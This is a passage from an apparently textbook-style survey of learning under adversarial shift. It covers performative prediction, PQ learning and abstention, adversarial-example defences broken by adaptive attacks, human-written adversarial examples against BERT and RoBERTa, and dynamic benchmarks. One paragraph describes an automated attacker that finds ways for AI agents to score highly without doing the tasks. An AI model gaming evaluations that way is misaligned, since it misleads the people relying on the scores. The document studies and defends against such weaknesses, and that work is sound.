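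Retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose the telephone company's price is z = 3θ/4, so that the product is worthless if nobody owns it, and the company can make at most one unit. Then ρ is 3/4, and retraining must converge. Starting from θ = 1, the company makes 0.75 the next year, then 0.5625, and eventually almost nothing, because each year it chooses the best quantity for the previous year's price. But its loss once the price responds is −θ²/4, so making nothing is the worst choice and making one unit is the best. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn more generally that stable models can be far from optimal.

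Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is within 2Ks/γ of every optimal one if the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most K per unit change in z. In the first telephone example, with θ between 0 and 2, this bound is 1 and the actual distance is 2/3. In the example where the company shrinks to nothing, the bound is 1.5, which is larger than the whole range of choices. The bound is therefore useful only when the response is weak.

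The optimal model also has a drawback, because a learner can reduce its loss by making people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, which we adapt to loans. Half of all borrowers are risky. The bank predicts that risky borrowers will default with probability 0.5 + θ and the rest with probability 0.5 − θ. Its interest rates make these predictions partly self-fulfilling, so the actual probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

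| Model | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, θ = 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal, θ = 0.333 | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's predictions exactly match the actual default rates. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes their actual default rates further apart and makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. A bank that cared about its borrowers or about honest forecasts might well prefer the stable model here.

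When the loss does measure what the learner cares about, the learner can try to minimise it directly. This is generally harder than finding a stable model, because the loss after the response need not be convex even when the original loss is. Miller and colleagues give conditions on the loss and the response that make the loss after the response convex, and algorithms that use these conditions. For the company, if the price is 1 + cθ, the loss after the response is (1/2 − c)θ² − θ, which is convex as long as c is at most 1/2. With c = 1/4, a company at the stable amount of 1.333 could try making 1.4 for a year. Its loss would fall from −0.889 to −0.91, giving it a reason to increase the amount further.

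If the company is confident that the price is a straight-line function of the amount it makes, it can do this faster. Its first two years of retraining give prices of 1 and 1.25 at amounts of 0 and 1, which is enough to work out the line and go straight to the optimal amount of 2. This is risky because 2 is outside the range it has tried. If demand ran out at 1.5, the plan would fail, and the company would find out only after making the product.

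## When any input may come and the learner may abstain

Spammers get explicit images past content filters by distorting them in obvious ways, such as putting a large coloured rectangle over part of the image. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show that adversaries don't always limit themselves to small changes. In its model, the adversary may send any inputs, but a fixed rule f in the class H still determines every input's true label. For the bank, every transfer above some unknown amount would be fraudulent and every smaller one honest, whoever sends it.

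### Why the learner needs to abstain

The bank's sample had no transfers between about $399 and $613, so the true threshold could be anywhere in that gap. If the threshold is $600 and the bank uses its $613 filter, an adversary who sends only $605 transfers makes the filter misclassify every one. A larger sample would narrow the gap, but the adversary needs only one amount that the filter misclassifies.

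Suppose the bank may abstain, for instance by holding a transfer until a person has checked it. If it abstains whenever the thresholds that fit its sample disagree about a transfer, it never makes an error. It abstains on only about 0.6% of transfers from the old distribution.

Abstaining on everything would also prevent all errors, so abstentions need a penalty. But if every abstention carried the full penalty, the adversary could send only amounts in the gap, and the bank would have to either take the penalty each time or risk an error. One solution is to penalize only abstentions on ordinary inputs, meaning those from the distribution that produced the training sample.

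With that penalty for abstaining, abstaining whenever hypotheses disagree can be far too cautious. Suppose fraudulent transfers all fall in one unknown range of amounts, possibly very narrow, and the bank's 10,000 labeled transfers are all honest. Any amount missing from the sample could be in that range, so the bank would abstain on it, even if nothing about the transfers had changed.

### PQ learning

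Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides where to abstain. In their model, P is the training distribution and Q is any distribution of test inputs. The learner gets n labeled examples from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q. It outputs a hypothesis h and a set S of inputs on which it will use h, and it abstains on all other inputs. The learner succeeds at PQ learning if, for every P, Q and f, with probability at least 1 − δ,

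(share of P outside S) + (share of Q that is inside S and that h gets wrong) ≤ ε.

No learner can guarantee a low abstention rate on Q, because Q might contain only inputs unlike anything in P. But the abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two distributions. If 90% of Q comes from P and 10% from another distribution, the learner abstains on at most 10% + ε of Q.

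### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, can PQ-learn any class of finite VC dimension d. In the realizable case, it works as follows:

1. Choose an h in H that fits all the training examples, and start with an S that contains every input.
2. Among the hypotheses in H that agree with h on every training example, find the rival c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs in S.
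3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, remove from S every input on which c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In the example with the unknown range, h can be the hypothesis that flags nothing. Suppose the bank has 10,000 test transfers, of which 3,000 are for exactly $612, an amount missing from the training sample. A rival that flags only a narrow range around $612 agrees with h on all the training transfers but disagrees on 30% of the test transfers, so Rejectron removes that range from S. If every other gap between neighbouring training amounts contains only a few test transfers, Rejectron then stops. The bank has no data that could show whether the $612 payments are fraud or, for example, purchases of a popular new phone.

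The error bound holds because the true rule f is one of the possible rivals. When Rejectron stops, h and f can therefore disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs that remain in S. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. No training example ever leaves S, and only a limited number of hypotheses define S, so by the usual VC argument few fresh draws from P fall outside it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the abstention rate on n fresh draws is at most

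(2d log₂(2n)/ε + log₂(1/δ))/n.

A smaller ε reduces errors but increases this bound on abstentions. The two are about equal at ε = √(2d log₂(2n)/n). For ranges of amounts, d is 2, so ε is 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. At 7.6%, a fraud ring that sent only 700 transfers of $612 could get them all through.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, ordinary realizable learning has error on the order of d/n, which is much smaller than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no PQ learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than a constant factor, even if it knows P and Q. Noise makes the problem harder. If the best hypothesis errs on 1% of examples in both training and testing, no learner can guarantee to keep both its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P below about 3.5%.

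Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid the slower rate by charging a fixed price α for every abstention, including those on the adversary's inputs. An error costs 1. Their learner chooses a probability of abstaining on each test input so as to minimise its worst-case loss over all the hypotheses that fit the training data. If the adversary replaces a share r of an ordinary test batch, the average loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

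αr + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

With α = 0.1, r = 30%, d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this is 3.6%. The bank would lose 3% even if it knew which inputs the adversary had replaced and abstained on exactly those.

### The cost of computing S

Rejectron can find each rival with one call to empirical risk minimisation. It builds a dataset containing n + 1 copies of every training example with h's label, and one copy of every test input still in S with the opposite label. The rival is the hypothesis with the fewest errors on this dataset. But empirical risk minimisation is NP-hard for many simple classes.

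Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that accepting or rejecting a whole test set at once is no easier than PQ learning if the method has to work for every training distribution. They show how to turn any efficient algorithm for the first task into an efficient PQ learner, and earlier work gives strong evidence that no efficient PQ learner exists for half-spaces. However, they also give an efficient PQ learner for half-spaces that can query the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

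### The order of moves

Rejectron's guarantee also holds when the adversary picks the test inputs directly instead of drawing them from a fixed Q. The learner first trains h. The adversary sees h, the training data and an ordinary batch of test inputs, and replaces as many of those inputs as it likes. The learner then chooses S. The adversary can work out which S each possible batch would produce, because the algorithm is deterministic.

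A learner that chooses S before seeing the test inputs has no such protection, because the adversary can look for an error inside S and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies of it to the test set, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on this test set. A simplified version of Rejectron made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

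But the learner must be able to wait for a batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an image filter could answer immediately and then run a daily check for suspicious clusters. If the senders see S and then choose a new batch, the old guarantee doesn't cover that batch, so the bank would have to run Rejectron again before acting on it.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to agents that take a series of actions, such as a car that learned to drive on dry roads and is now in a blizzard. The agent follows one policy that fits its demonstrations, and stops as soon as any of a small set of alternative policies would act differently. To choose the alternatives, it needs recordings of an expert in the new conditions, but these need not include the expert's actions.

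### One input at a time

A bank that has to decide on each transfer as it arrives has no batch to inspect. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study this case. The adversary first fixes a clean distribution μ and a true rule f in H. Each of T rounds then has three steps:

1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it doesn't, nature draws a clean input from μ.
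2. The learner sees the input and either predicts its label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the true label.

Every wrong prediction counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts against the learner only when the input is clean. The learner never finds out which inputs were clean. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. A wrong prediction wastes work, while abstaining only means waiting until the branch is known.

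Real-valued thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary can force a deterministic learner to err in every round if it cannot abstain. A learner that abstains whenever the thresholds consistent with past labels disagree makes no mistakes and rarely abstains on clean inputs. It abstains on the nth clean input only if that input is closer to the true threshold than every earlier clean input on the same side. At most two of the first n clean inputs are the closest on their side, and the clean inputs are equally likely to come in any order, so the probability of abstaining is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most about 20. Injected inputs have true labels, so they can only narrow the range where the thresholds disagree.

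This rule is again too cautious for ranges of amounts. The learner has to risk some mistakes, so it needs a way to ensure that it learns enough from each one.

### The weighted shattering potential

Suppose first that the learner knows μ. Let V be the version space, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from μ. For thresholds, ρ_1 is the probability that a clean input lands in the gap. Goel and colleagues' learner reduces these probabilities one at a time, starting with ρ_d. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs on average. They conjectured that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d.

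Blanchard and colleagues prove this by combining all the probabilities into one weighted shattering potential:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + ... + β^d ρ_d(V).

The learner chooses β. For each input x, it computes Θ_0, the potential of the hypotheses in V that label x as 0, and Θ_1, the potential of those that label it as 1. If both are more than three-quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label with the larger potential. After a mistake, it removes every hypothesis that gave the wrong label.

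When the learner makes a mistake, the true label is the one with the smaller potential, so the potential falls to at most three-quarters of its previous value. It starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never falls below 1, because f stays in V. If the learner makes M mistakes, then (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d is at least 1, which gives

M ≤ d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

To bound the clean abstentions, take any k inputs. If they are shattered both by the hypotheses that label x as 0 and by those that label it as 1, then V shatters the k inputs together with x. It follows that

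Θ_0 + Θ_1 ≤ Θ(V) + E(x),

where E(x) adds up, for each k from 0 to d − 1, β^k times the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh draws. The learner abstains only if Θ_0 + Θ_1 is more than 1.5 Θ(V), which requires E(x) to be more than half of Θ(V). If x is clean, then x and k fresh draws are simply k + 1 fresh draws. The average of E(x) is therefore ρ_1 + βρ_2 + ... + β^(d−1) ρ_d, which is at most Θ(V)/β. A quantity with that average exceeds Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β, so the learner makes at most 2T/β clean abstentions on average. An injected x can make E(x) large more often, but abstaining on it is free.

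For d = 5, T = 10,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most 160 mistakes and, on average, at most two clean abstentions. Setting β to 100 lowers the bound on mistakes to 80 but raises the bound on clean abstentions to 200. These bounds hold even if the adversary adapts to everything in earlier rounds, and the learner doesn't need to see the label after abstaining. However, computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d.

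For example, suppose the learner is learning a threshold that can be any amount between $0 and $1,000, clean amounts are spread evenly over that range, and β is 10,000. While the gap is at least 10 cents wide, one of the two labels always leaves a potential of at most three-quarters, so the learner predicts. Each mistake at least halves the gap. After at most 15 mistakes, the gap is so narrow that the learner abstains on everything inside it, and the adversary's midpoint strategy stops working.

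### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know μ could try to estimate ρ_k from past inputs, but the adversary can distort the estimate. A set of past examples is open if hypotheses in H could label it in every possible way while fitting the other past examples. In a purely random stream, the share of single examples that are open would estimate ρ_1. The adversary can push this share toward zero without teaching the learner anything by injecting thousands of copies of an old input.

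Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a potential that sums β^k over all open sets, where k is the size of the set, and doesn't estimate a probability. Here β is at most 1/4, and the learner uses the same three-quarters rule. Each new example multiplies the potential by at most 1 + β, and each mistake reduces it to at most three-quarters of its value. The potential starts at 1 and never falls below 1, because the empty set always contributes 1, so the number of mistakes is at most about 3.5βT.

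For clean abstentions, the proof counts the past examples that would have made the learner abstain if they had come last. There are at most about 2d/β of them when β is small. An oblivious adversary fixes its injected inputs in advance, so the clean inputs are again equally likely to come in any order. The ith clean input therefore triggers an abstention with probability at most about 2d/(βi), which adds up to the order of (d/β) log T. Giving older examples more weight removes the logarithm. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, setting β on the order of T^(α−1) gives, up to constant factors,

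T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) clean abstentions.

Both are on the order of √(dT) when β = √(d/T). Ignoring constants, that is about 224 at 10,000 rounds and 2,236 at a million for d = 5. With μ known, the learner would make at most 240 mistakes and two clean abstentions in a million rounds. The earlier algorithm in Yu and Blanchard (2026), *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, was the first to work for every class of finite VC dimension, but its balanced rate grows as T^(3/4).

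Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for a class of VC dimension 1, every learner's total errors must grow at least as fast as √T. In their proof, the inputs are the nodes of a tree in which each node has about √T children. The true rule labels 1 only the nodes on a hidden path down from the root. The game has about √T blocks of √T rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of the next node on the path, and exactly one child is labeled 1. One randomly chosen block is clean and the adversary injects all the others, but every block looks the same to the learner.

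Until the learner has seen which child is labeled 1, predicting a new child's label has about a 1/√T chance of being wrong. Abstaining has the same chance of falling in the clean block, where abstentions are penalized. Over T rounds, these risks add up to order √T. A learner who knew μ could recognise the injected blocks, abstain in them without penalty, and make at most one mistake in the clean block.

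Blanchard and colleagues extend this construction to every d. Any learner that averages at most A clean abstentions must make at least on the order of dT/A mistakes on some problem, so their algorithm is optimal up to constants against oblivious adversaries. The bound is useful for showing how fast errors must grow, but not for estimating how many there will be. Its constant is 1/1,024, so for d = 5 and T = 10,000 the lower bound is less than one error.

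### When the injections adapt

If the adversary chooses its injections after seeing earlier clean inputs, the reordering argument fails, because reordering the clean inputs could change the injections. Blanchard and colleagues' method for this case runs a separate predictor for each of many possible lists of clean rounds and combines the predictors with multiplicative weights. It works for classes of finite *reduction dimension*, which means that fixing a limited number of labels can produce a number of different version spaces, restricted to any n inputs, that grows only polynomially in n.

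The table leaves out constant factors.

| Clean distribution | Adversary | Class | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | Any of VC dimension d | d log T | 1 |
| Unknown | Oblivious | Any of VC dimension d | T^α | d·T^(1−α) |
| Unknown | Adaptive | VC dimension 1 | T^α | T^(1−α) log T |
| Unknown | Adaptive | Linear rules on p features | T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | p⁵ T^(1−α) log⁵ T |

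For linear rules on two features and T = 10,000, p⁵ log⁵ T is about two million, so this bound is useful only for much longer streams. Edelman and Goel give a method for this two-feature case whose total errors grow as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Goel and colleagues give one for axis-parallel boxes whose total errors grow roughly as √T for a fixed number of features. It remains open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive injections when the clean distribution is unknown.

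## Testing a hypothesis against an adversary that moves after it

Suppose a vendor tells the bank that its fraud filter is wrong on only 0.3% of transfers. The usual evidence for such a claim is a held-out sample, a set of labeled examples that the vendor did not use in training. If the vendor settled on the filter h before looking at the sample, and the n examples are independent draws from D, Hoeffding's inequality gives

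P(|L_test(h) − L_D(h)| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²),

where L_test(h) is the share of the held-out examples that h gets wrong. For n = 10,000, the right side is 5% when t is 0.0136. The vendor can therefore be 95% confident that the filter's loss on D is within 1.36 percentage points of its test score, however complicated the filter is. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points.

This bound holds only for D. The $613 filter would make about 32 errors on 10,000 transfers from the old distribution, but its loss rises from 0.3% to 2.8% once the senders respond. If the bank knows that an adversary can change at most a share r of the examples, it can add r to its bound. Here the senders change 2.5% of transfers and every change causes an error, so the loss rises by 2.5 points. An adversary who can choose every example needs only one input that the filter gets wrong. A perfect score on 10,000 examples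 doesn't rule out such an input, because it is consistent with an error rate of up to 0.03% at 95% confidence.

A held-out sample is more useful if the tester can work out the worst response to each example. In our example, a sender can cut a fraud by at most $100, so the tester can subtract $100 from each held-out fraud and count how many fall below the threshold. For the $613 filter, that would be about 280 of the 10,000 transfers. Hoeffding's inequality applies to this count too, because whether a sender can beat the filter depends only on the filter and the original transfer. If the $100 limit is right, the bank would then know, to within 1.36 percentage points, its loss after the senders respond.

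### Proofs, searches and stored examples

An image has far too many permitted alterations for a tester to try them all. The tester wants to know the classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of images that it labels correctly under every permitted alteration. There are three common ways to estimate it:

- Prove, image by image, that no permitted alteration causes an error. The share of images with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.
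- Search for alterations that fool the finished classifier. The share of images that survive is an upper bound, because a better search might fool more.
- Run the classifier on altered images stored from earlier tests, often ones that someone made to fool a different classifier. This also gives an upper bound, but it can be a very loose one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, includes one network with both kinds of bound. On CIFAR-10, where an adversary may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, the network is proven robust on 32.24% of the test images and withstands the attacks tried on 32.64%, a difference of 40 images out of 10,000. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the top-ranked network, which has no proof of robustness. Proofs have been hard to scale to large networks, as Hanneke and Shaeiri note, so most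 claims of robustness depend on how good the search for successful attacks was.

### Defences that failed under better attacks

Early searches were often poor. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". The standard attack, PGD, follows the gradient of the loss. These seven defences made that gradient missing, random or too extreme to use, so PGD failed even though alterations that would fool the network still existed.

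Athalye and colleagues found ways around each problem. When a step such as rounding had no useful gradient, they ran the network as usual but substituted a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. When a network used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

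One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of 0s and 1s. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack they had built for it. Images altered to fool another network lowered accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who can't. The new attack lowered accuracy to 30%, so the test with images made for another network had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 37 points. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at about 50%.

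By 2020, researchers tested nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and defeated all of them. Almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but many of those attacks were copied from ones that had beaten earlier defences.

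The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then make the network's output jump, so the gradient at one point is little help in predicting the output nearby. The designers had tested the defence with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which reduced accuracy from 50% to 0.16%.

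| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images toward more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |

The designers of the resizing defence tested it against a small, fixed set of resizings and dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack, and counted it as a success only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten. Tramèr and colleagues studied another defence, a randomised classifier that got unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

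Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of obfuscated gradients. Two of them are that random guessing finds errors a gradient search misses, and that allowing larger alterations doesn't make attacks more successful. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show these signs, so their absence is not conclusive.

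### Robust accuracy in 2026

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. RobustBench accepts that they can't be standardised, but argues that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, accurately estimates robustness for most networks that meet certain restrictions. Its leaderboard shows each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its lowest accuracy under any known attack. For most networks the two are almost the same, though this may partly be because nobody has tried a custom attack on them.

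The exceptions can change the ranking. MeanSparse is added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. The table shows its effect on three networks, two tested on CIFAR-10 and one on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

| Network | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
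| The same with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, leading network | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse seems to help under AutoAttack and hurt under attacks adapted to it. Its designers reported in 2024 that on ImageNet, a larger dataset, it raised the best score under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 59.64%. Given the other results, an attack adapted to MeanSparse might well reverse such a small gain.

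The 73.71% network dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network from 2017 scores 44.04% on the same leaderboard, so robustness has improved, but the best network still fails on about a quarter of the images. Perfect robust accuracy isn't a sensible target, because an attack can change an image so much that it no longer fits its original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading network, estimates from a small study that this would limit people to about 90% on the attacked images.

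A single score also depends on the size of the permitted change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 robust networks with attacks that search for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. This gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every size limit at once. When they measured changes by Euclidean distance, varying the limit moved 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ranking.

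Scionis and colleagues also combined several attacks, and chose how to divide a fixed number of passes through the network among them. They designed the combination using 17 of the networks and tested it on the other 13. With 12,000 passes, it was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 when the limit applied to the Euclidean size of the change, and on 10 of the 13 when it applied to each pixel. They rate an attack by comparing it with the best result from their whole collection, so a new attack might still beat one with a perfect rating.

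### People who write examples against the current model

People can also search for examples that fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to do this for natural language inference, the task of reading a passage and deciding whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each writer received a passage and a label, wrote a statement to fit the label, and saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people then checked the labels of the examples that had fooled the model. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new model on the examples collected so far.

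| Round | Model under attack | Share of written examples that were confirmed errors | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, trained on round 1 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The later models were probably harder to fool, but the higher limit on tries may explain part of the change, because writers could spend longer on passages where they were failing. The third round also added new kinds of text. Its error rate on Wikipedia passages, the only kind in the first two rounds, was 6.9%.

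Nie and colleagues kept a test set from each round, containing only examples that had fooled that round's model. The next table gives accuracy on these examples. Random guessing would score 33%. "Standard data" means existing datasets for the task, and the last three models used one more of these datasets than the first two.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
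| BERT, standard data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, standard data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| RoBERTa, with round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, with rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa, with all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Training on round 2 raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test set from 19.3% to 44.3%. But writers then found enough new errors to build a test set on which the improved model scored 20.4%. These low scores are partly by design and don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

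Stored examples can also make comparisons between models unfair. With standard training data, RoBERTa scores far higher than BERT on round 1, where people wrote the examples to fool BERT. BERT scores higher on rounds 2 and 3, where people wrote the examples to fool RoBERTa, even though BERT is the weaker model on the standard tests.

Language models can now write some of the adversarial examples. In *AdversaBench* (2026), an attacker rewrites a question up to five times, stopping if the model under test fails, and three judges vote on whether it really failed.

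### Whether more rounds help

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, study how much a model can improve through repeated rounds like these. They assume that some hypothesis is perfect on the underlying distribution D, but that training can leave an error rate of up to ε on any data it uses. After each round, annotators find all the new model's errors on D. The next training set mixes the original data and the errors from each earlier round in equal parts. The final classifier is a majority vote of the models from all rounds.

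Three rounds bring the error down to the order of ε². To see why, suppose the original data come from D.

1. The first model errs on at most ε of D.
2. Half of the second model's training data are the first model's errors, so it can repeat at most 2ε of them. The two models therefore err together on at most 2ε² of D.
3. The second model's own error on D can be as high as 2ε, because D supplied only half its data. The third model's data are one-third the first model's errors and one-third the second's. By the same argument, it errs together with the first on at most 3ε² of D and with the second on at most 6ε².

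The vote is wrong only where at least two models err, and those examples make up at most 11ε² of D. If ε is 1%, the vote's error is at most 0.11%.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the vote's error stays at ε²/8 or more no matter how many more rounds follow. One difficulty is that models can forget. Once the training set has 100 equal parts, a model with a 1% error rate could get every example in one of those parts wrong. In simulations on CIFAR-10 and a language dataset, Shirali and colleagues kept only examples that a single model could get right, yet the vote's error never reached zero. A design that takes a vote of three such votes reduces the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of training.

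Wrong labels cause a further problem. Suppose there are two possible labels, coin flips decided the labels for 5% of D, and ε is 1%. Every model gets about half of the coin-flip examples wrong, which is 2.5% of D, and may get up to another 1% of D wrong. At least 71% of the errors that annotators find in the first round are then coin-flip examples, from which the next model can learn nothing.

These results measure error on D, but an adversary who chooses the examples could keep sending inputs from the 0.11% of D where the vote is wrong.

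*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) uses repeated rounds to repair benchmarks for AI agents. An automated attacker looks for ways to get a high score without doing the tasks, a coding agent fixes the flaws, and the attacker tries again. For benchmarks that were already well designed, three rounds brought the attacker's success rate close to zero, though a different attacker might still find flaws.

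### Checking a claim of robustness

Someone reading a test report can ask five questions:

1. **What did the tester see?** A tester who knows less than the real adversary will probably miss weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues recommend assuming that an attacker at least knows the network's design and training method and can submit inputs to it.
2. **What could the tester change?** A result for small changes to every pixel doesn't cover large changes to a few pixels. The report should also say whether the tester checked that altered examples still fit their labels.
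3. **How large was the budget?** If attacks were still becoming more successful when the tester stopped, a longer search would probably have found more errors. The tester should also count an image as fooled if any of the attacks worked on it. If two attacks each fool 30% of images, and never the same ones, robust accuracy is at most 40%, although each attack alone would suggest 70%.
4. **Was the model frozen?** The search has to come after the last change to the model. If the developers fix the errors it found and run the same attack examples again, they are testing on stored examples, and they need a new search to find out whether the fix created other weaknesses.
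5. **What follows if the search failed?** Only that these methods found nothing within this budget. If a tester tries 100,000 random alterations of an image and none of them works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of the permitted alterations would fool the model. But an adversary needs only one, and may have a better way to look for it than guessing at random.
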